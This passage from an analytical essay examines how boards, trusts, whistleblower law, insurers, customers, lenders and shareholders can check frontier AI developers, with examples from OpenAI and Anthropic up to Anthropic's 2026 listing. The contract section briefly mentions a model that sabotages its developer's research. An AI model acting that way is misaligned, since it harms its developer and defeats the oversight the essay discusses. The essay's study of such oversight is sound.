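Sutskever, as a director, could have used Murati's account of the safety board to trigger Tarn's procedure by stating in writing that a required review had not happened. The written evidence would have shown which parts of his memo were second-hand. The expert could then have asked OpenAI's lawyers whether they had cleared the model to skip its review. That check might have taken an afternoon, but five days would not have been enough to judge a pattern of behaviour over several years.

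The board could have kept Murati's name out of its papers, though Altman might have guessed it. Altman would also have had a chance to respond, which WilmerHale found the board had not given him. Microsoft would have received a statement of what the concern was and was not about, with the date of the next update, and would have had less reason to prepare for OpenAI's collapse.

Under the procedure, the staff could still have left, Microsoft could still have hired them, and Murati would still have thought that OpenAI needed Altman. It would also have given Altman ten days to organise against the directors, which was what they most wanted to avoid. The procedure is meant to stop a release, whereas the board wanted to replace a chief executive. The most likely result is a narrower dispute about one safety review, with stricter reporting to the board afterwards and Altman still in charge. That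 would have disappointed the directors, but they would probably have kept their seats.

### Who can stop a release now

Under Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally have the final say. But Sharma notes that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already creates much of the risk.

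The Trust's main power is over the directors. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. If the chief executive insisted on a dangerous release, the Trust could replace directors who supported it, and the new board could overrule or dismiss the chief executive. The release could easily happen before these steps were finished.

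A special share gives the seven founders a combined 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. They could defeat a proposal to delay a model even if every other shareholder backed it. They can't use that share to choose the Trust's directors, so the arrangement protects both the founders and the Trust from outside shareholders.

Gioino reported in June, before Anthropic published its prospectus, that a supermajority of investors could abolish the Trust. Fried likes this arrangement because it discourages the Trust from going too far. If the founders' special share counts in such a vote, investors can't reach a supermajority without the founders. Outside investors also have little power to enforce the Trust's rules. Sharma explains that to sue over them, an investor or group generally needs to hold at least 10% of a defined class of voting shares for a year and throughout the case.

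OpenAI's arrangement is more direct. Since its restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed all the company's directors, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto safety decisions and halt releases. But nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, which Fried says Altman selected. A committee member who wants to stop a release must therefore oppose colleagues who sit on that board, and staff could still threaten to leave, as they did in 2023. Investors in either company should ask whether these bodies have ever delayed a model against the chief executive's wishes.

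### Protection for employees who warn

Most employees who see a problem can't stop a release, so they have to tell someone who can. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer can't punish them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with power to act that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it and report to directors every quarter. OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline after the 2023 crisis.

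Employees can also go to the SEC if a safety problem makes a company's statements to investors false. A company can't use a confidentiality agreement to prevent this, and if a tip leads to penalties above $1 million, the employee can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. But neither law offers general protection to an employee who warns a customer, a journalist or an outside evaluator.

That gap became important in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that OpenAI said all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information. Korbak, who wrote that talking to METR was his job, said the company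 told him in person, but not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR.

The third, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked for it to be removed. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR.

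Outsiders can't tell who is right. The three feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but in November OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR. They also said that colleagues had become afraid to speak, which could do lasting damage even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. If the rule for departing auditors had applied, OpenAI would have had to state whether it had disagreed with the three about safety, and they could have filed their replies alongside its account. METR could also have told investors whether it had lost access to anything.

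### What a resignation tells outsiders

An employee who has given up on internal channels may resign in public. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. The Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development.

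It is fairly easy to believe that Coxon is sincere. He left two months before his stock options would have vested, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Few people would give up shares in a company about to go public as a marketing stunt. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). His agreement makes Coxon's account more credible, since he knows the research well and still works there.

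However, the warning gave investors little to check. Coxon described the harm clearly but did not name a model, a failed test or a decision that Anthropic should reverse. Hubinger gave City AM's readers much the same warning about the future but stressed that the risk from current models was low. Customers had no new reason to stop using Claude that week, though an investor with a ten-year horizon had more to think about, including the chance that Congress would act.

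A rough calculation shows why details matter. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer is hiding a serious safety problem. A general warning from a departing researcher might be twice as likely at a company with such a problem, say 30% a year against 15%. After one, the investor's estimate should rise to:

(10% × 30%) / (10% × 30% + 90% × 15%) ≈ 18%

Now suppose the researcher names a particular review that the company skipped. Fewer people resign with a claim that specific, but the chance of one might be ten times as high at a company with a hidden problem, say 10%, as at a sound company, say 1%. The same calculation then gives about a 53% chance of a hidden problem. The inputs are guesses, but a specific claim deserves much more weight because people rarely make one when they leave a sound company.

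Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team working on controlling highly intelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 and said that managers had no intention of giving the team the resources they had promised (Fortune, 2024). His statement was useful to outsiders because an investor could ask OpenAI how much computing power it had promised the team and how much the team received.

An employee's silence after resigning is less reassuring than it seems, because they may have signed an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped such terms in 2024 after the press revealed that departing staff who refused them could lose shares they had already earned. Investors can ask a developer whether any former safety employees are still bound by such an agreement. They can also ask people who left what decision they objected to, whom they told, and what answer they got.

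## What insurers, customers, lenders and shareholders do with the information

Outsiders can act on a specific warning, but they may not. Insurers react most visibly, because every policy has a price and a list of exclusions. Shareholders' reactions are much harder to identify, because many other things affect a share price.

### What an insurer charges for not knowing

An insurance premium starts with the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by its size. The insurer adds its running costs, plus a charge for uncertainty because it has to hold spare capital in case its estimate is wrong.

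Suppose a hospital uses Tarn-4, the invented model, to answer patients' questions, and wants $10 million of cover against harmful answers. For simplicity, assume any claim costs the full amount. The insurer's best estimate is a 2% chance of a claim each year, but it thinks the true figure could be as high as 6%. It adds half of that gap to its best estimate when it sets the price. The table shows how an audit could change the price.

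| | No audit | Reassuring audit | Audit that finds a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate of a claim | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| High estimate | 6% | 3% | 5% |
| Expected loss | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Charge for uncertainty | $200,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Running costs | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Yearly premium | $450,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |

The reassuring audit saves the hospital $150,000 a year, even though the insurer's best estimate hasn't changed. If a hundred hospitals use the same model and rely on the same audit, each could pay a small share of the audit's cost and still save a substantial amount overall.

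The last column shows that a hospital with a bad audit pays more than one with no audit, so it would rather not show the insurer the result. The insurer can ask for a list of completed audits before it quotes a price, and refuse to pay claims if the list turns out to be false.

Insurers can also demand changes. After heavy losses from ransomware in 2020 and 2021, many cyber insurers refused to renew policies unless customers required a second proof of identity at login. This requirement probably did more for security at small companies than years of advice. An insurer covering AI could insist that a hospital keep its model's filters on, but it would first need evidence that filters reduce claims.

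### Exclusions and specialist cover

Ordinary business insurance was written before chatbots were a concern, and much of it neither mentions AI nor excludes it, but insurers have been adding exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude claims arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional advisers. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI, which could include a claim over a letter that an employee wrote with a chatbot's help.

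An exclusion is a crude response to poor information. An insurer may exclude AI risks because it can't tell careful customers from careless ones and can't set a price both would pay, even if it doesn't believe that AI is dangerous. Better safety information could therefore lead insurers to restore some of the cover they have withdrawn.

Specialist insurers already sell policies on that basis. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer cover, arranged by the startup Armilla, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than in an initial assessment. If a chatbot gave correct answers 95% of the time when Armilla tested it and later fell to 85%, the policy could pay. This cover requires a measured starting point, so the test is part of the product. AIUC-1 serves a similar purpose for AI agents.

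The amounts insured are small compared with the dangers that frontier developers describe. Specialist policies seem to be limited to tens of millions of dollars per customer. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought the real figure was much lower. Even $300 million is only 0.03% of the $1 trillion outbreak in the researcher's memo about Tarn-4.

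### Losses too large to insure

Suppose the insurer sells the $300,000 policy to 1,000 hospitals. It collects $300 million a year, spends $50 million running the business and expects 20 claims costing $200 million in total. If the claims are independent, there will be no more than 31 in at least 99 years out of 100. A bad year with 31 claims would cost the insurer about $310 million in payouts, which it can survive.

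But all 1,000 hospitals use the same model. If a faulty update makes Tarn-4 give the same dangerous advice everywhere, they all claim at once. A 2% yearly chance of that event has the same expected cost, $200 million a year, but the insurer would lose $10 billion at once, possibly in the first year. An audit that narrows the estimate from "up to 6%" to "up to 3%" doesn't reduce the size of that loss. The insurer would have to limit how many customers of one model it covers, or buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers.

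Reinsurance has limits too. The world's reinsurers together hold roughly three-quarters of a trillion dollars of capital, and they also need it for hurricanes and earthquakes. A trillion-dollar outbreak would exhaust it. Demand is also low among the companies that might cause one, because a developer can't lose more than it is worth and has no financial reason to buy cover beyond that amount.

Nuclear power shows one way to insure part of a very large loss. A 1957 American law requires each reactor site to have private insurance, now $500 million. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors share the additional cost, up to a total of about $16 billion, so each owner has a reason to care how the others run their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own inspectorate, whose ratings affect what the plants pay for some of their insurance.

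Frontier developers could form a similar pool, and they might then press their most careless competitor harder than any regulator does. The arrangement is flawed because liability is capped at the size of the pool, and victims depend on Congress for any compensation beyond that. Fair contributions would also be harder to set for AI developers, whose models differ more than reactors do. Still, nuclear power is the clearest example of an industry in which safety inspections, premiums and shared liability affect one another.

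### Customers and cloud partners

Public buyers have begun to write safety into their purchasing rules. The European Commission supports voluntary model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI. For high-risk uses, the supplier agrees to keep a risk management system, document how the product works, allow for human oversight and submit to audits. In the United States, a White House memo of April 2025 told federal agencies to include terms on testing and monitoring in their AI contracts, and to stop suppliers from training public models on the government's private data without consent.

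These terms are useful to a city that buys software for sorting benefit claims. They cover the product in its intended use, so they would do little about a stolen model or one that sabotages its developer's research.

Private contracts tend to protect the developer. Standard business terms usually limit what a customer can recover to about a year's fees. If the hospital pays Tarn $2 million a year and faulty advice costs it $10 million, it could recover a fifth of its loss at best. Most of the safety terms in these contracts bind the customer, who must not use the model for purposes such as weapons or fraud and can lose access for breaking the rules. Microsoft promises to defend business customers against copyright claims over what its AI produces, but only if they keep the built-in filters on. This gives customers a financial reason to leave a safeguard in place, and developers could use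 the same approach for more dangerous kinds of misuse.

A large customer can negotiate for more. The hospital might ask Tarn to report any serious failure to it within 72 hours, to keep the tested version available for six months, and to let it stop using and paying for the model if an outside evaluator withdraws a finding that the hospital relied on. The last term would tie some of Tarn's revenue to the audit's findings. Few customers have the bargaining power to get all three terms, and those that do could easily use it to get a lower price instead.

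Some customers want fewer safeguards. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, for example, was about limits that the company refused to drop. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon contract was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, but a smaller developer with one dominant customer might have dropped its limits.

A cloud partner has more influence than most customers and more complicated motives. Under the agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI made in October 2025, if OpenAI declared that it had built artificial general intelligence, an independent panel of experts had to verify the claim before some of Microsoft's rights changed. The clause protected Microsoft's financial interests and had little to do with safety, but partners could also tie contractual rights to a safety threshold and have independent experts,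 rather than either company, decide whether it has been met.

Partners may also compete with the developer they depend on. In June, during a dispute over a flaw in Anthropic's models, analysts questioned the motives of Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also sells rival models. One told Fortune (2026) that Amazon would "view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases". Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor, and dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the capability in question as normal. A developer that expects a partner to use a safety report against it will share less. A contract can help by having the developer give the details to an outside evaluator, who tells the partner only whether the developer has kept its promise.

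### Loans with a safety target

A lender could reward safety with a lower interest rate, as some already do for environmental performance. In a sustainability-linked loan, the borrower pays slightly less interest if it meets a target, such as a cut in emissions, and often slightly more if it misses. The Dutch company Philips took out the first well-known one in 2017. Sustainability-linked bonds usually have only a penalty for missing the target, most often an extra 0.25 percentage points of interest a year.

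The Italian power company Enel promised bondholders extra interest if its power stations emitted more than 148 grams of greenhouse gases per kilowatt-hour in 2023. They emitted 160, so Enel had to pay an extra €2.5 million a year on each €1 billion of bonds.

Many targets have been much easier to meet. A 2022 Bloomberg investigation of more than 100 linked bonds found that most had climate targets that were weak, irrelevant or already achieved. In 2023, the British financial regulator warned banks about unambitious targets and conflicts of interest in the loan market. The finance researchers Julian Kölbel and Adrien-Paul Lambillon compared linked bonds with similar ordinary ones and found that many issuers saved more from a lower starting interest rate than they could pay in penalties for missing the target. Some issuers can also repay a bond before the penalty applies.

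Nobody involved in a sustainability-linked loan has much reason to object to its terms. The borrower wants an easy target and a green label. The banker wants the business and may have a quota for sustainable lending. The lender earns more if the borrower misses the target, even though it is supposed to want the borrower to succeed.

Suppose Tarn borrows $1 billion at an interest rate that falls by 0.05 percentage points if its filters pass an outside test. Passing saves it $500,000 a year, but the filters cost it about $40 million a year in lost sales to drug companies. For the loan alone to remove the financial incentive to weaken the filters, the discount would have to be about 4 percentage points, 80 times as large.

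If Anthropic borrowed $10 billion on the same terms, the discount would save it $5 million a year. The company made about that much in sales every hour, on average, in the first nine months of 2026.

The contract for a safety-linked loan should therefore set not only a target and a discount but also the version of the test and who runs it. The first measurement should come within months, because a penalty in year five means little to a company whose models are out of date within a year. The target should also require something the developer isn't already doing. Any penalty could go into a fund that pays for independent audits, so that the lender doesn't profit when the developer misses the target.

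An ordinary loan covenant looks more promising than an adjustable interest rate. When Digital Generation Systems broke its debt limit, its lenders cut its credit and restricted its spending, which mattered far more than a small change in interest would have. A bank could refuse further advances to a developer whose outside evaluator has lost access, or that has released a model without a test it promised to run. The bank would only have to check whether the evaluator still has access, without having to price the danger. A developer with plenty of willing investors might borrow elsewhere, so the covenant would work best when money is scarce.

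### Letters before the offering

Shareholders can write to a company, vote, sue or sell. Several large investors wrote to Anthropic before its offering. In October 2026 Mark Levine, the New York City Comptroller, asked the company to postpone its listing (AFP's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026)). Levine, who oversees pension funds with about $330 billion for more than 750,000 people, warned that a catastrophic accident after the listing could badly hurt the share price (金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026)). In early November Levine repeated the warning and also complained about weak shareholder rights (البيان's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026)).

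The city had very little to bargain with. Its existing stake in Anthropic was worth less than $10 million, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*, or about 0.003% of the money Levine oversees. Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access on the day the letter became public, but Dario Amodei had promised such access in September, so the letter probably didn't cause it.

On 21 October, SOC Investment Group, which Binnie describes in a Reuters report as an adviser to union pension funds, wrote to Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, three of the underwriters selling the shares, urging them to postpone the sale. *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO* attributes the request to safety concerns. On 10 November the group wrote to prospective investors, advising caution. Its campaign summary, *Artificial Intelligence*, also gives financial reasons, including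 the claim that buying shares in or soon after a public offering has usually lost money.

Neither the company nor the banks delayed the offering, which isn't surprising, because underwriters earn their fees when an offering goes ahead. A letter to the banks might have worked better if it had identified something they could be liable for, such as a specific statement in the prospectus that SOC could show to be wrong.

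Some critics opposed the offering for reasons that had little to do with dangerous models. *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public* (Scherer, 2026) argues that workers, small investors and retirees would bear the losses when the company's bills came due. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), so many of the buyers were unlikely to read 93 pages of risk factors.

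### Votes on AI proposals

Shareholders of a listed company can put proposals to a vote. Most of these votes are advisory, so the board can ignore even a majority. Support for proposals about AI varies widely, according to the companies' own counts.

| Company and date | What the proposal asked for | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix, June 2024 | A report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 43% |
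| Apple, February 2024 | Much the same | 37.5% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | A report on the risks of how it obtains data for AI | 36% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | A report on misinformation from generative AI | 18% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Much the same | 17% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | A board committee on AI | 10% |

The low figures for Alphabet and Meta are partly due to their founders' voting power. Alphabet's founders hold special shares that give them a little over half of the votes. If they voted against the proposal, the 18% in favour came from the other 49% of votes, so about 37% of those votes supported it. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of Meta's votes, and the same calculation gives about 44% support among the rest. These adjusted figures are close to the support at Apple and Netflix.

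None of these proposals concerned catastrophic accidents. Investors seem to have been more comfortable with workers' rights, copyright and misinformation, which resemble questions they already knew how to vote on.

In June 2026 Alphabet's shareholders voted on Proposal 11, a request that the company explain how it would prevent governments from using its cloud and AI services for surveillance, censorship and targeting. More than 40 investors with $1.15 trillion under management backed it, as did Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world (Nolan (2026), in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). The coalition's members directly held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares, or 0.05% of the company. They did not expect to win, but hoped that pressure would lead to a review.

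Such votes may become rarer, because the SEC is moving to leave shareholder proposals to the states. Its long-standing rule lets an investor who has held $2,000 of shares for three years put a proposal on the ballot. In October 2025 Atkins, the agency's chair, argued that state law decides whether shareholders may bring advisory proposals, and that Delaware law probably gives them no such right. The next month, SEC staff stopped giving their view on most company requests to leave proposals out. Texas lets certain companies require a proposer to own 3% of the shares or $1 million worth, and to ask holders of two-thirds of the votes for support.

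There is a fair argument for a high threshold, because a proposal takes a company's time and money, and a shareholder with $2,000 invested can impose that burden on everyone else. But a high threshold also removes one of the few ways a small pension fund can publicly raise a safety question with a board. In April, SOC joined other investors in urging votes against Amazon directors, whom they accused of suppressing shareholder proposals (SOC Investment Group).

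In its newest proposals, published on 30 November, SOC asks Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to disclose the return on their AI investments. Spending on data centres is easier to put to a vote than the danger of a model, and shareholders can want these figures even if they disagree about what AI means for the future of humanity.

### Reading Anthropic's share price

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). It had enlarged the offering before the sale, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, so buyers at the offer price gained 17% in a day, while buyers at the opening price lost 13%.

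The share price doesn't show whether investors cared about the warning of extinction. At the close, the company was worth about $1.3 trillion, a value that three investors could reach in different ways. One could ignore catastrophe altogether. A second might think the business would be worth $1.44 trillion if nothing went wrong, and take off 10% for the chance that an accident makes the shares worthless. A third might have read every page, put the chance at one in a thousand, and taken off almost nothing.

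Even an investor who thinks extinction is likely has no reason to pay less for Anthropic's shares. If everyone dies, cash and government bonds are worthless too, so selling the shares offers no protection. An investor does have reason to pay less because of disasters that would ruin the company but not the rest of the economy, such as a deadly accident followed by lawsuits or a ban. The share price may therefore reflect almost none of the risk of extinction, however well informed the buyers are.

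Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026) reports that buyers also wanted a lower price because of the company's losses, its huge commitments and a fall in technology shares. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) notes that the final value was well below the $2 trillion first expected. A scandal at Nvidia had also just unsettled investors in AI. The warnings may have lowered the price somewhat, but nobody could separate their effect from that of these other factors.

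A 17% rise does not suggest unusual enthusiasm either. Underwriters generally set the price a little low, and the average American offering since 1980 has risen by almost a fifth on its first day. Demand for Anthropic's shares was still strong, whatever the reason, because they rose on a day when the Nasdaq index fell 2.3% (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026)) and American share indexes reached seven-month lows (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

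An event study would be a better test. Researchers take the change in a company's share price around the news and subtract the change in the overall market, which leaves an estimate of what investors thought the news was worth. This works only if the news was a surprise and nothing else important happened at the same time. Anthropic's prospectus meets neither condition, and the company had no earlier public share price to compare against.

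There is little research of this kind on AI incidents. The closest good evidence comes from hacking. Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues found that American companies lost around 1% of their value, on average, after attacks that exposed customers' financial details. That was far more than the direct costs, because investors also expected lost sales and higher spending on security. The evidence on AI is mostly anecdotal. The largest well-known fall after an AI failure came in February 2023, when Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after an advertisement for its Bard chatbot contained a mistake about a telescope. The mistake hurt nobody, and the shares probably fell because investors worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft.

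Anthropic's decision on 30 November to pause general releases of advanced models is a more promising case, because the company's shares were trading by then. A researcher could compare their movement with that of shares in cloud partners and other AI companies. But OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on AI capability the same day, so even this comparison would not cleanly isolate the effect of Anthropic's decision.

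### Safety or speed

Investors disagree about whether their own influence makes AI developers more careful. Anthropic's timing is one reason to think it favours speed. In September, soon after Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its share sale to counter OpenAI's momentum, according to three sources cited in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Randall's *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, by contrast, called going public "ill-advised" for OpenAI at that time. Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a competitive advantage (Direct Message News).

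A listed company also has to report its sales every three months. Sharma asks whether the authority to stop a release would survive a missed revenue target, which is probably the hardest test an investor could set. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has already shown how some investors respond to pressure. In March, according to Fortune, two of the company's backers, Lightspeed and Iconiq, contacted other investors to look for a way out, and Amazon's chief executive declined to take Anthropic's side in a meeting with the defence secretary. Other investors thought the stand would do the company little harm.

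Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School found only three for-profit companies with guardians who could override investors to protect a mission: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Ben & Jerry's ended up in an open fight with its parent company, and OpenAI's board lost its struggle in five days. Three companies are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that investors usually find a way to push back.

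The opposing argument is that investors have more to lose from an accident than anyone except its victims. This argument is strongest for pension funds and index funds, which own part of nearly every listed company and so share the losses that one company causes the others. Suppose a risky release would add $50 billion to a developer's value but cause $80 billion of expected losses at other companies. A founder who owns 2% of the developer and nothing else would gain $1 billion. A fund that owns 0.5% of every company would gain $250 million on the developer but lose an expected $400 million on the rest, so it should vote against the release.

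Such funds often can't avoid the risk by selling, which gives them more reason to vote and ask questions. In a letter about SpaceX, three pension officials acknowledged that they would become shareholders if the company joined the main share indexes, whatever they thought of how it was run. *The Letter Before the S-1*, by Cape Fear Advisors, calls these funds captive. AkademikerPension, a Danish fund that was free to choose, banned its managers from buying SpaceX shares (ai-CIO's *Council of Institutional Investors Warns of SpaceX Governance Risk*).

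There is some evidence that broad owners act this way. José Azar and colleagues found in 2021 that companies cut carbon emissions more when the three largest index fund managers owned more of their shares, though ownership may not have been the cause. But BlackRock, the largest of the three, supported only about 4% of environmental and social proposals in the year to June 2024. An index fund manager pays the full cost of a campaign against a careless company, while its competitors' funds share the benefit.

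The argument also has an important gap for AI, because an index fund owns the chip makers, cloud companies and customers that profit when AI advances quickly, and it owns more of them every year. In Pensions Age's *Anthropic IPO could expose pension diversification ‘blind spot’*, the consultancy Isio warns that Anthropic's listing could concentrate pension schemes' money still further in a few technology businesses. If the release in the example also added $40 billion to the value of suppliers and partners, the fund would gain $50 million overall and, by this argument, should vote for it. The calculation would also leave out deaths and other harm that don't appear in any company's accounts.

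For now, the pressure towards speed looks stronger, because the investors behind it can withhold money or hire away the staff, while the pressure towards safety consists mostly of letters. Anthropic is partly protected from both. Its founders' special share and the Trust leave ordinary shareholders with few ways to force a decision, and at the opening bell Amodei said that the company "will not bend to either business nor political pressure". Anthropic paused releases eleven days later. Shareholders could still respond to future pauses by selling, which would lower the share price and make it harder for the company to raise money and to pay its staff in shares.
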